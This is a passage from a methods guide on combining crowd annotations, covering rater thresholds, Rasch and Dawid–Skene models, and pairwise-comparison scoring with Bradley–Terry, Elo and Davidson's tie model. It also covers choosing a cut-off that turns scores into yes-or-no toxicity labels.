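Calling every visible bird a duck would have scored 58.3%, as would answering no every time, and GLAD barely did better. The full model's results suggested that some raters picked out only ducks, some also accepted grebes, and some accepted geese as well, so they differed in what they counted as a duck. GLAD may have treated agreement among the raters who accepted other birds as skill. Much of the full model's 7-point gain over majority vote probably came from separating raters who looked for different features, so the gain shouldn't all be credited to correcting thresholds.

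### Rating scales and severity

Raykar and Yu extend the Dawid–Skene approach to ratings in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*. They assume the true label is still yes or no, as when a lesion is either malignant or benign, and that a rating from 1 to 5 expresses how strongly the evidence supports yes. Each rater has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each of the scale's four boundaries, which makes eight rates. A more compact version gives each rater four thresholds on a continuous scale of perception and two numbers for skill.

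Both versions ranked items better than majority voting on four datasets. For 420 colon scan segments rated by seven radiologists, a cancerous segment scored above a harmless one 88% or 93% of the time, depending on the version, against 70% for majority voting. For 100 headlines that raters had scored for surprise, the new methods raised the corresponding figure from 61% to about 77%. But when Raykar and Yu converted the scores into yes-or-no labels, majority voting was right 88% of the time, against 79% and 86% for the new methods. The margins of error overlap because there were so few headlines, but a method can rank items better and still put the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place.

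The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, is simpler. It explains a student's answers by the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. For yes-or-no labels, the same idea gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = item's strength − rater's severity

A rater's severity is their reluctance to say yes, so it acts as a personal threshold. A comment with a strength of 1 gets a yes 73% of the time from a rater with a severity of 0, and 50% of the time from one with a severity of 1. The model uses the same amount of noise for every rater. This makes it easier to fit, but its results don't show which raters are careless, so researchers have to check for that separately.

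Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied a version of this to 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. The model takes the comment's hatefulness and subtracts how much hatefulness the question requires, the rater's severity, and the size of the step from one answer to the next.

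Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the severity estimates, which means that nearly all the variation in them reflects real differences between raters. This figure may be somewhat too high, because a rater who misses a joke will probably answer several of the ten questions too harshly, and the model treats those answers as separate evidence.

A rater may also need more than one severity estimate. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fits a separate Rasch model to posts about each of eight social groups, so a rater can be strict about one group and lenient about another. The analysis needs no correct answers, since it measures only how readily each rater reports hate compared with the others.

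| Method | Rater's skill | Rater's threshold | Differences between items of the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | No | No |
| Dawid–Skene | Yes | Yes, through the two error rates | No |
| GLAD | Yes | No | Difficulty |
| Welinder and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Strength, in one or more dimensions |
| Raykar and Yu | Yes | Yes, one per boundary | No |
| Rasch models | No | Yes | Strength |

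### What the votes can't settle

Suppose a pool's thresholds average 1 and the comments' strengths average 0. Subtracting 1 from every threshold and every strength leaves the differences x − tⱼ unchanged, so every vote keeps the same probability. A strict pool labelling ordinary comments therefore has the same vote probabilities as an average pool labelling mild ones. We can learn from the votes that Ana is stricter than Ben, but not whether either of them is too strict.

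Each method needs an outside assumption to fix the zero point. Dawid–Skene and the model of Welinder and colleagues assume that items come in two classes. This is reasonable for ducks, and if the votes form two distinct clusters, the boundary belongs between them. Comments more likely vary continuously in toxicity. Without a gap between clusters, assuming two equal groups tends to put the zero point near the middle of the researcher's collection. The same comment could then count as toxic in a mild collection and harmless in a vicious one.

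A better way to fix it is to use items with known labels. Whitehill and colleagues suggest holding those labels constant while the model estimates everything else. When the target is average perception, a population survey could again supply the known labels.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models the questions that Kennedy and colleagues had asked people. When they held each comment's hatefulness at the value from the human data, all nine models had a lower severity than the median person, meaning they reported hatefulness more readily. They also fitted a scale to the models' answers alone. It ordered the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.92), but it couldn't have shown that the models leaned towards yes as a group, because it has its own zero point.

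They also found that a model's severity varies. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly stricter, and cut one model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by about 46%. Most models also had different thresholds for comments about different groups, and all nine reported hatefulness more readily when the target was Muslims.

Some models also give the votes the same probability if every label is reversed and every rater is assumed to be usually wrong. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this reversed solution by starting the fit from the majority vote. Han and colleagues rule it out by requiring each rater to say yes more often to positive items than to negative ones, but their model then cannot represent a rater who understood the question backwards.

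### Enough votes in the right places

A rater's threshold is hard to estimate from a few votes. If a rater with noise of 0.5 labels comments of known strength, all of them exactly at the threshold, twenty votes give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.14. Five votes give an error of 0.28, which is more than half the spread in thresholds between raters if σ_t = 0.5. The error is larger with real data, because the strengths are also estimates and most comments are not borderline. Crowds also share the work unevenly. In one dataset that Wullschleger and colleagues used, 164 raters labelled 34 items each on average, but the standard deviation was 79, so many of them must have labelled only a handful.

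Raters also need items in common, as they do for comparing yes-rates, but they don't all have to label the same ones. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, each rater labelled 20 new comments, which overlapped with other raters' comments, and 6 from a shared reference set. Chains of shared comments linked all the raters, and everyone saw both mild and extreme examples.

A researcher can check a fitted model by simulating votes from it and comparing the number of items with zero, one, two or more yeses with the real data, as Han and colleagues did. Another check is to change the assumed share of positive items, say from 50% to 20%, and fit the model again. Labels that switch depend more on that assumption than on the votes. Starting the fit from different values can also reveal problems, but agreement between the results is only weak evidence that the fit is right. In a simulation by Whitehill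 and colleagues, GLAD gave almost the same accuracy from 50 random starting points, but a stable fit can still be wrong if raters have thresholds that the model ignores. The most direct check is to hide some of the known labels during fitting and see whether the model recovers them.

### When majority vote holds up

On real data, these corrections often improve only slightly on majority vote. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority vote, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and several models from educational testing on six datasets with known answers. The testing models gave the best labels on four, but by small margins, and no method was best on all six. Using separate error rates for each class helped most with photographs of similar-looking animals. On a set of everyday photographs with about 51 votes each, majority vote was already right 99.2% of the time, so there was almost nothing to correct.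 Because these comparisons used questions with right answers, they are little guide to how much correction would help with toxicity.

More complex methods can also reduce accuracy. Lefort and colleagues trained an image classifier on outdoor scenes with eight possible labels and at most three votes per image. It reached 81.1% accuracy with Dawid–Skene labels and 85.6% with majority-vote labels. One likely reason is that Dawid–Skene had to estimate 56 error rates for each rater from very few votes. A yes-or-no question requires only two per rater, so the risk is smaller.

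Shared mistakes are a problem for all these methods. In a simulation by Lefort and colleagues, 24 of the 30 raters each had the same error rates as one of the other six. Dawid–Skene recovered 75.5% of the labels, majority vote 71.0% and GLAD 64.5%. A variant that sorted raters into ten groups with similar errors did best, at 81.5%.

Correcting votes helps little unless the correction distinguishes between raters. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked people whether images contained a given concept, such as a lizard. They calculated probabilities from the votes using a single error rate of 13% for everyone, and this did about as well as majority vote. When they also used an image-recognition model's estimate for each image, they needed only about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy, but that improvement came from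 new information about the images rather than a better understanding of the raters.

de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, recommend a plain majority vote for panels of 10 to 15 language models. It is simple, and they cite earlier studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD when a moderate number of raters were individually good. This is sensible for sorting news stories by topic. For hate speech, a majority of the nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested would probably say yes too often by human standards. Replacing the vote with Dawid–Skene would not reliably fix that, unless some of the comments also had human labels.

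## Collecting comparisons and turning them into scores

Correcting votes for thresholds takes many answers from each rater. Researchers can avoid estimating thresholds by asking which of two comments is more toxic, because the rater then only compares the two comments.

Suppose raters' readings of the two comments vary independently. The difference between the two readings then has mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation √(σ_p² + σ_p²) = √2 σ_p, which gives the probability from Thurstone's law that a randomly drawn rater picks A:

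P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (√2 σ_p))

With σ_p = 0.5, raters pick the stronger of two comments 56% of the time if the comments are 0.1 apart and 92% of the time if they are 1 apart. The formula doesn't include threshold diversity, but it includes perception ambiguity twice because the rater has to read two comments. The total spread for a vote is √(σ_p² + σ_t²), so a single comparison is noisier than a single vote whenever σ_p is larger than σ_t.

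Ana and Ben can therefore still disagree, because they weight swearing and digs differently. Given the reply about the headline and a comment with two swear words and one dig, Ana would pick the reply and Ben would pick the comment.

In *WorldJen* (2026), seven raters compared clips from six AI video generators. One rater judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed only 66.9% of the time. If all seven had shared the same perceptions and been as consistent as that rater, they would have agreed about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences between people, although one rater's consistency is weak evidence of how consistent the other six were.

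Comparisons don't remove shared bias either. If an irrelevant feature adds 0.3 to the strength that every rater perceives and σ_p = 0.5, raters will pick a comment with that feature over an equally toxic comment without it 66% of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

Researchers usually want a score for each comment, but the number of times raters picked it as more toxic is a poor one. A comment picked in six of ten comparisons with vicious comments is probably more toxic than one picked in six of ten comparisons with mild ones. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, add that counts don't show how far apart two items are, even when they rank the items correctly.

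Statistical models look for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Thurstone's model uses the formula with Φ. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores. The two models give almost the same results. If we scale them so that both predict 76% at a certain score difference, at three times that difference Thurstone's model predicts 98% and Bradley–Terry 97%. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the choice between them a matter of preference.

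The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each comment's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The scores therefore account for the strength of a comment's opponents. For example, a comment needs a high score to be expected to win six of ten comparisons against vicious comments.

Any such model must meet two conditions, which Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. First, the researcher has to set the zero point, usually by making the scores average zero, because the answers don't fix it, just as votes don't. Second, the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through other items. If raters compare mild comments only with mild ones and vicious comments only with vicious ones, nothing in the data shows how far apart the two groups are.

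A comment that wins every comparison causes a different problem, because raising its score always improves the fit, without limit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add a mild prior assumption about the scores, which reduces errors when there are few raters. They also advise against spending money on obvious pairs, because unanimous answers show which item is stronger but very little about how much stronger it is.

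The distances between scores depend on the raters as well as the comments. In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's software, a difference of 1 equals about 0.95 σ_p and means that 75% of people pick the higher item. If perceptions of the same comments vary more in another pool of raters, its scores will be closer together even if the average perceptions are identical.

### Elo ratings

Narimanzadeh and colleagues calculate scores with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players in the late 1950s. It updates two ratings after every comparison. The expected result for A is:

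E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the current ratings. (The formula printed in Narimanzadeh and colleagues' paper has them the wrong way round, which would make the lower-rated item the favourite.) Two comments 200 points apart have an expected result of 76%, which is what Thurstone's model predicts for comments one σ_p apart. The new rating is:

R_A + k(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if the rater picks A, 0 if the rater picks B, and ½ for a tie. The constant k limits how far one comparison can move a rating. Suppose three comments start at zero and k = 40:

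| Answer | Expected result for first-named comment | Points it gains | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50.0% | 20.00 | 20.00 | −20.00 | 0.00 |
| A over C | 52.9% | 18.85 | 38.85 | −20.00 | −18.85 |
| B over A | 41.6% | 23.36 | 15.49 | 3.36 | −18.85 |
| A ties with C | 54.9% | −1.97 | 13.52 | 3.36 | −16.88 |

In the second comparison, A had a slightly higher rating than its opponent and gained 40 × (1 − 0.529) = 18.85 points. In the third, B gained more because it beat a higher-rated opponent. A lost a little in its tie with C because its expected score was above 0.5.

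Each comparison raises one comment's rating by as much as it lowers the other's, so the average stays at zero. A comment rated zero is average for this collection, whether the collection is mild or vicious, and the researcher still has to choose a cut-off.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) show in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* that, without ties, each Elo update is a small step towards the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. After a single pass through the data, the scores are usually still far from the best fit, and recent comparisons count for more than early ones. Giving recent comparisons more weight suits chess players, whose skill changes, but not comments, whose toxicity stays the same throughout.

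Narimanzadeh and colleagues therefore run through all the comparisons repeatedly, in random order, until the ratings are stable. A smaller k makes the ratings fluctuate less but requires more passes. Repeating the comparisons adds no evidence, and the rating of a comment that has won every comparison will keep rising slowly with each pass.

Their Python package seems to use e as the base where the standard formula has 10. In its published example, a gap of 56.7 points gives an expected result of 53.5%, whereas the standard formula gives 58.1%. This only stretches the scale, but the package's ratings shouldn't be read as chess ratings.

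Researchers can also fit the Bradley–Terry model directly. In a test by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (*Finding the Signal in the Spam*, 2026), fitting it to 250,249 comparisons took less than a second, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to prefer Elo.

### Forcing a choice or allowing ties

Researchers have to decide whether a comparison form should offer "equal" as well as "A" and "B". Without "equal", a rater who can't tell which comment is more toxic has to guess.

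Suppose raters can't order comments that they perceive as less than 0.5 apart, and σ_p = 0.5. If two comments are equally toxic on average, raters will be unable to order them 52% of the time. If the comments are 1 apart, this will happen 22% of the time, and guessing when it does will lower the share of raters who pick the more toxic comment from 92% to 87%. The guesses reduce precision somewhat but favour neither comment, and over many raters a split near 50–50 correctly suggests that two comments are close.

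*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices give a decision made under conflict or indifference the same weight as a decisive one. It describes an interview in which someone had to give a kidney either to a patient with one dependent who would live 10 more years, or to a patient with no dependents who would live 20 more years. A person can find such a choice very hard without thinking the options equal. A labeller comparing a comment full of swearing with a politely worded racist one could have the same difficulty.

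People may thus answer "equal" for different reasons. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) mentions a website that lets people explain why they can't decide, for example because they like both ideas or know too little about one. Letting people decline to choose may also make the work more pleasant. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button because it had been found to reduce stress and fatigue in earlier image tests.

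Hui and Berberich tested the tie option directly in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021). For each of 12 web searches, online raters judged which document was more relevant in all 66 pairs of 12 documents, and each pair received at least three answers. Some tasks required raters to pick one document, while others also let them answer "equivalent". The last three rows of the table cover pairs to which trained judges had given different grades.

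| | Forced choice | Tie allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of "equivalent" | – | 39% |
| Fleiss' kappa between raters | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Consistent triples | 96% | 75% |
| Combined label matches trained judges' order | 81% | 62% |
| Combined label reverses it | 19% | 7% |
| Combined label is a tie | – | 31% |

A triple is consistent if, for example, A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C. Most of the inconsistency came from ties. When A tied with B and B tied with C, A usually did not tie with C. This needn't be a mistake. If a rater perceives three documents at 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 and can't order any that are less than 0.5 apart, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first.

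The tie option removed wrong answers as well as right ones. Nearly a third of these pairs had no winner in the combined label, but when there was a winner, it matched the trained judges' choice 90% of the time, compared with 81% under forced choice.

Hui and Berberich then merged the two answers that named a winner to see whether raters agreed on when to call a tie. Kappa fell to 0.073, barely better than chance. Some raters evidently needed a larger difference between the items than others did before naming a winner, so the tie option had brought back a personal threshold.

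Ties still carry information. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1%. Discarding ties made the models seem easier to tell apart than they were.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice. In their simulation, counting a tie as half a vote for each item narrowed the margins of error but also shrank the differences between scores. This is sensible advice when several raters will compare each comment with its neighbours, because their guesses will largely cancel out. A tie option is more useful when the researcher wants to know which items people find indistinguishable, or when a pilot shows that forced choices frustrate raters. (In simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, a moderate number of ties even improved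 the labels.)

### Davidson's model

A tie option calls for a model that predicts ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) lists the classic ones. Glenn and David added a minimum noticeable difference to Thurstone's model in 1960, which is comparison ambiguity by another name. Rao and Kupper did the same for Bradley–Terry in 1967. Davidson's version, from 1970, instead adds a parameter ν for how readily raters call ties:

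P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + ν e^((s_A + s_B)/2))

P(tie) = ν e^((s_A + s_B)/2) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + ν e^((s_A + s_B)/2))

If ν is zero, there are no ties and this is the Bradley–Terry model. With ν = 1, it predicts:

| s_A − s_B | A | Tie | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The researcher normally estimates ν together with the scores. According to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), Davidson's procedure always finds the best fit if there is one, but it can be slow. The paper offers an alternative. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits the model to experts' comparisons of paintings and adds a penalty that keeps some scores close to the experts' ratings on a five-point scale. This gives the scores a familiar scale, but the ratings depend on the experts'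 personal thresholds, which comparisons were supposed to avoid.

Szczecinski and Djebbi show that counting a tie as half a point in Elo implicitly assumes Davidson's model with ν = 2, in which equal items tie half the time. If the actual share of ties is p, they suggest setting ν to roughly 2p/(1 − p), which gives 1.3 for the 39% of ties in Hui and Berberich's experiment. This estimate will be too low if many pairs are far apart, because such pairs seldom tie. The updates work as before, except that the expected result becomes the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie under the chosen ν.

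The choice of method matters a lot if raters overuse ties. Suppose 100 raters compare two comments, and 6 pick A, 2 pick B and 92 call a tie. Counting ties as half-votes gives 52 to 48, a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.08. Davidson's model, fitted to this pair alone, ignores the ties and gives a difference of 1.10, based only on the 6 to 2 split. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects to this, since 92 ties are surely a sign that the two comments are close. When many pairs share one ν, though, an unusually high number of ties on one pair does pull its scores together.

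But a shared ν assumes that all raters call ties equally readily, and Hui and Berberich's results suggest that they don't. If Ben answers "equal" whenever he would have to think, the model will treat the comments he saw as more alike than they are. The researcher should compare raters' tie rates on similar pairs, and could give each rater a separate ν if each has answered enough questions.

### Careless raters and position bias

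A rater who clicks at random picks each comment half the time. If 20% of the answers are random, a comment that would have won 76% of its comparisons wins 71%. Random clicking therefore shrinks the differences between scores, so the researcher needs more answers to get the order right.

Some raters favour one side of the screen. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, distinguish people who always click the same side to finish quickly from people who do so only when they are tired or unsure. Their model adds a term γ for each rater's preference for the left:

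answer = s_left − s_right + γ + noise

A positive answer means that the rater prefers the left item. For most raters, γ should be zero. In a task about which of two people looked older, the method flagged 17 raters. One had an obvious bias, clicking left 63 times and never right. Another clicked left 90 times and right 270 times, so that rater was probably looking at some of the pictures. A third had a split of 32 to 48, which is far less conclusive, because a rater with no bias toward either side would get a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues set the method so that about one in ten flagged raters would be flagged wrongly.

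Placing items on the left or right at random stops this bias from favouring any particular comment, although the bias still adds noise. The precaution also matters for AI raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that three language models reversed their preferences on 24% to 45% of the items when the order of the two answers was swapped.

Models can also estimate how reliable each rater is. One approach, which Shejole and colleagues use, gives each rater a reliability β:

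P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, a rater with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks A 73% of the time. A rater with β = 0 is guessing, and one with β = −1 usually gives the wrong answer. The method estimates the scores and the reliabilities together:

1. Start with provisional scores and reliabilities.
2. Give each comparison a weight, which is largest when the current estimates make the outcome hard to predict.
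3. Raise β for raters who tend to pick the higher-scoring item, and lower it for those who don't.
4. Recalculate the scores, giving more influence to raters with a high β, and shift them so that they average zero.
5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle, then return to step 2, and stop when nothing changes.

Shejole and colleagues tested this on two collections with known answers. In one, 4,091 raters judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 raters judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs each method ordered correctly. In CrowdBT, an earlier method, β is instead the chance that a rater answers according to the scores rather than their reverse.

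| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces was tiny, probably because the people who assembled that dataset had already removed raters who failed easy test pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added enough artificial spammers to make up 44% of the raters, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while their method was among the most robust. In simulations without hostile raters, estimating rater reliability slightly reduced accuracy when data were sparse. A researcher with screened raters and only a few answers from each may do just as well with plain Bradley–Terry.

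A low β, like a low skill estimate in GLAD, may only mean that a rater reads the items in an uncommon way. Toxicity, unlike a face's age, has no true value to recover, and giving such raters less influence moves the toxicity scores away from the population's average perception and towards the most common reading.

It is therefore worth looking at a rater's answers before discarding them. In an example from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 18 people compared methods of processing video. One of them scored 2.72 on a measure of unusual answers, above the usual limit of 1.5. That person disagreed with the others about three methods but otherwise answered much as they did, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk kept that person's answers. For crowdsourced comparisons, Narimanzadeh and colleagues suggest calculating the items' ratings without a rater's answers, then checking whether that rater tends to pick the higher-rated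 item.

### How many comparisons are needed

N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 820 pairs for 41 items and 499,500 for 1,000, but raters don't have to compare every pair.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues estimated the number with a pilot on 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk said which of two conversations showed more disagreement, or that the two were equal. Two raters judged each of the 820 pairs, for a total of 1,640 answers at $0.20 each, and nobody could judge more than 50. The resulting ranking looks sensible, with an argument about whether masks work in first place and a chat about snow in New York in 40th.

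The researchers treated the ratings from all 1,640 answers as correct and labelled conversations above the median as controversial. They then recalculated the labels from random subsets of the answers, for different numbers of conversations, and measured the match with the F1 score. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found, and a perfect score is 1. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given F1 grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of conversations. By this rule, labelling 1,000 conversations with an F1 of 0.8 would take about 16,000 comparisons, or $3,200 at the pilot's rate. Each conversation would appear in about 32 comparisons.

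Narimanzadeh and colleagues fitted this rule to the data and did not prove it. It also fitted their simulations, where they knew the true strengths, but going from 41 conversations to 1,000 is a large extrapolation. The rule implies that the pilot needed about 350 comparisons for an F1 of 0.8. From that starting point, 1,000 conversations would need about 8,600 comparisons if the number grew in proportion to N, and about 210,000 if it grew with N². Over the small range the pilot covered, N and N log N are hard to tell apart.

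There is some theoretical reason to think that 16,000 is not far too low. Shah and colleagues proved that, with well-chosen pairs and a correct model, the average squared error of the scores is proportional to N divided by the number of comparisons. To keep that error constant, the number of comparisons must therefore grow in proportion to N. But this result is about errors in scores, and the number of wrong labels also depends on how many items lie close to the cut-off.

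The pilot's benchmark is a bigger problem, because it came from the same answers as the labels it was used to check. If raters misjudged a conversation, the error affected both the subset and the full set, so the two still agreed. A subset containing all the answers would score a perfect 1 however wrong they were. An F1 of 0.8 in the pilot therefore shows how well fewer answers reproduce the result from 1,640. The match with the population's average perception is probably lower. A researcher running a similar pilot could split the raters into two groups, calculate scores from each and see how well the two sets of scores agree.

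Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that a new construct or a different pool of raters needs its own pilot. The choice of pairs also matters. Close pairs are the most informative, but if raters compare each comment only with its neighbours, small errors add up along the chain and the distance between its ends becomes uncertain. Random pairs avoid this but include some with obvious answers. If the rough order is known in advance, mixing close pairs with some wider ones is a reasonable compromise.

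### When experts compare the same pair

Even careful raters often disagree about comparisons. Jha analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared answers from six AI models. Two crowd raters and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs on a five-point preference scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. A personal threshold for what counts as a good answer can't explain this, since each expert saw both answers. The experts may weigh accuracy and clarity differently, or one may call a tie when the other picks a winner.

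Jha also looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. The experts and the crowd still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group called a tie while the other named a winner. More than half of the differences might therefore reflect how readily people call ties, but the opposite winners must come from different readings or carelessness. These pairs were probably easier than most, so 9.2% is likely an underestimate for the whole dataset.

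For the other pairs, the result depends heavily on how the researcher treats disagreements between the two raters in a group. If every disagreement counts as a tie, the experts and the crowd name opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. The figure is 29.8% under a rule that favours the first answer over the second and either answer over a tie. Two answers per group are too few to settle most of these cases.

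Both groups nevertheless ranked the six AI models in the same order, because many of the disagreements cancelled out over thousands of pairs. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place if there were ten. Disagreements cancel out less in labels for individual comments. Dozens of comparisons per comment will average out differences between individual raters, but if experts and the crowd consistently read a comment differently, more comparisons from the crowd will only measure the crowd's reading more precisely.

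## Setting the cut-off that turns scores into yes-or-no labels

Even perfect scores don't show which comments to call toxic. A rater who picks A over B finds A ruder, but both comments may be harmless or both may be vicious. Cui and Sato (2020) point out in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* that nobody can work out accurate labels from comparisons without knowing the classification threshold.

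Goldberger and Rudi (2026) explain in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that comparisons carry no information about the average level of the items, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes do. If every comment became one point more toxic, raters would still answer every comparison the same way. Comparisons therefore replace the raters' many personal thresholds with a single cut-off, which the researcher has to set for the whole dataset. If that cut-off is wrong, every comment that scores between it and the correct cut-off gets the wrong label.

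### A perfect ranking with a bad cut-off

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and the comparisons have put all 1,000 in the right order. Elo scores average zero. If they are spread evenly around that average, labelling every comment above zero as toxic gives about 500 yes labels, about 400 of them on harmless comments.

Precision is the share of yes labels that are correct, which here is 100 out of 500, or 20%. Recall is the share of truly positive items that get a yes, which here is 100%. F1 combines the two:

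F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33. The table shows what happens to the same perfect ranking with other cut-offs.

| Comments labelled toxic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Top 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Top 200 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Top 500 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

More comparisons would not help, because the comments are already in the right order. The average is a poor cut-off even when there is a clear gap between toxic and harmless comments. If toxic comments score three points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the groups hardly overlap. But because toxic comments are rare, the overall average is only 0.3 above the harmless average. About 27% of the harmless comments score above that cut-off, so precision is still only 29%.

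This problem can't arise in the simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues. They draw the items' true strengths from a bell curve centred on zero and define the correct label as yes for every item above zero. Elo scores average zero too, so the sign of an item's score gives its label, and the comparison method doesn't need to estimate a cut-off. (The simulated raters' thresholds also average zero, so the votes are not strict or lenient overall.) The simulation can show how well comparisons order items around the average, but not how well they label a dataset in which 10% of items are positive.

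Sometimes a researcher wants a label that means "above average for this collection", for example to compare the more controversial half of a set of conversations with the less controversial half. For a label with any other meaning, the researcher needs information from outside the comparisons.

### When the share of positives is known

If the researcher knows that 10% of the 1,000 comments are toxic, they can label the 100 highest-scoring ones as toxic. They might estimate that share by carefully labelling a random sample. With a sample of 200 comments, the estimate is typically off by about 2 percentage points, so the researcher might label 80 or 120 comments as toxic instead of 100, which gives an F1 of about 0.9.

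The share of toxic comments used to set the cut-off has to come from the same kind of collection as the comments being labelled. A figure for all comments on a platform would be much too low for comments that users had reported. The share also depends on who labelled the sample, since people with a high threshold for toxicity will mark fewer comments as toxic. A researcher who labels the top 10% of comments as toxic every month can't discover from those labels that comments are getting worse.

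Most comments in a random sample are far from the cut-off, so their labels help little in locating it. Once the comments are ranked, the researcher can choose ones closer to the cut-off to label.

### Votes on comments near the line

Cui and Sato describe earlier methods that sort all the items by comparison and then ask for direct labels to find the threshold. They consider sorting everything wasteful when only the labels matter, and propose asking instead which of two items is more uncertain. That makes sense for questions with right answers. With toxicity, raters would probably be most uncertain about comments near their own thresholds, so differences between those thresholds would affect the answers again.

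Direct votes bring it back too, but only for a few comments, where the researcher can afford enough raters to average it out. Suppose the true strengths of the 1,000 comments follow a standard bell curve, so the top 10% lie above 1.28. Perception ambiguity and threshold diversity are both 0.5, and the raters' average threshold is 1.28. The work could go like this:

1. Collect a few votes on every fiftieth comment in the ranking, to see roughly where the answers change from mostly no to mostly yes.
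2. Choose 20 comments around that point, evenly spaced between scores of 0.80 and 1.75.
3. Collect 15 votes on each, 300 in total. The expected share of yes votes rises from 25% for the mildest comment to 75% for the most toxic.
4. Fit one curve to all 300 votes, and put the cut-off where it crosses 50%.

The curve is the formula for a single vote, with the cut-off c in place of the average threshold:

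share of yes votes = Φ((score − c) / total spread)

Fitting a curve is better than looking for the first comment with a yes majority. A comment slightly below the right cut-off will often get eight yeses out of 15 by chance, but the curve uses all 20 comments. If every vote comes from a different rater and the scores are accurate, the estimated cut-off will typically be within about 0.05 of the right one. An error of that size mislabels about nine of the 1,000 comments, which gives an F1 of about 0.95.

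If the same 15 people vote on all 20 comments, the typical error rises to about 0.14, because the 300 votes reflect only 15 personal thresholds. An error of that size mislabels about 25 comments and lowers F1 to about 0.88. Recruiting many raters for this step is therefore worthwhile, even if each casts only a vote or two. At the rate from the Twitter pilot, ranking 1,000 items takes about 16,000 comparisons, so 300 votes add only about 2% to the number of answers.

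The votes put the cut-off at the pool's average threshold, which may not be where the researcher wants it. If that threshold is 0.5 too high, only 37 comments get a yes and F1 is 0.54, however many people vote. If the label is meant to follow a written rule, the votes should come from people who know the rule well. If it is meant to record average perception, someone still has to decide how much perceived toxicity is enough for a yes. The average threshold of a representative sample of the population is one reasonable choice.

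Raters who see only borderline comments may also adjust their thresholds to them. Mixing in some clearly mild and clearly vicious comments would give raters a better idea of the range.

### Reference items among the comparisons

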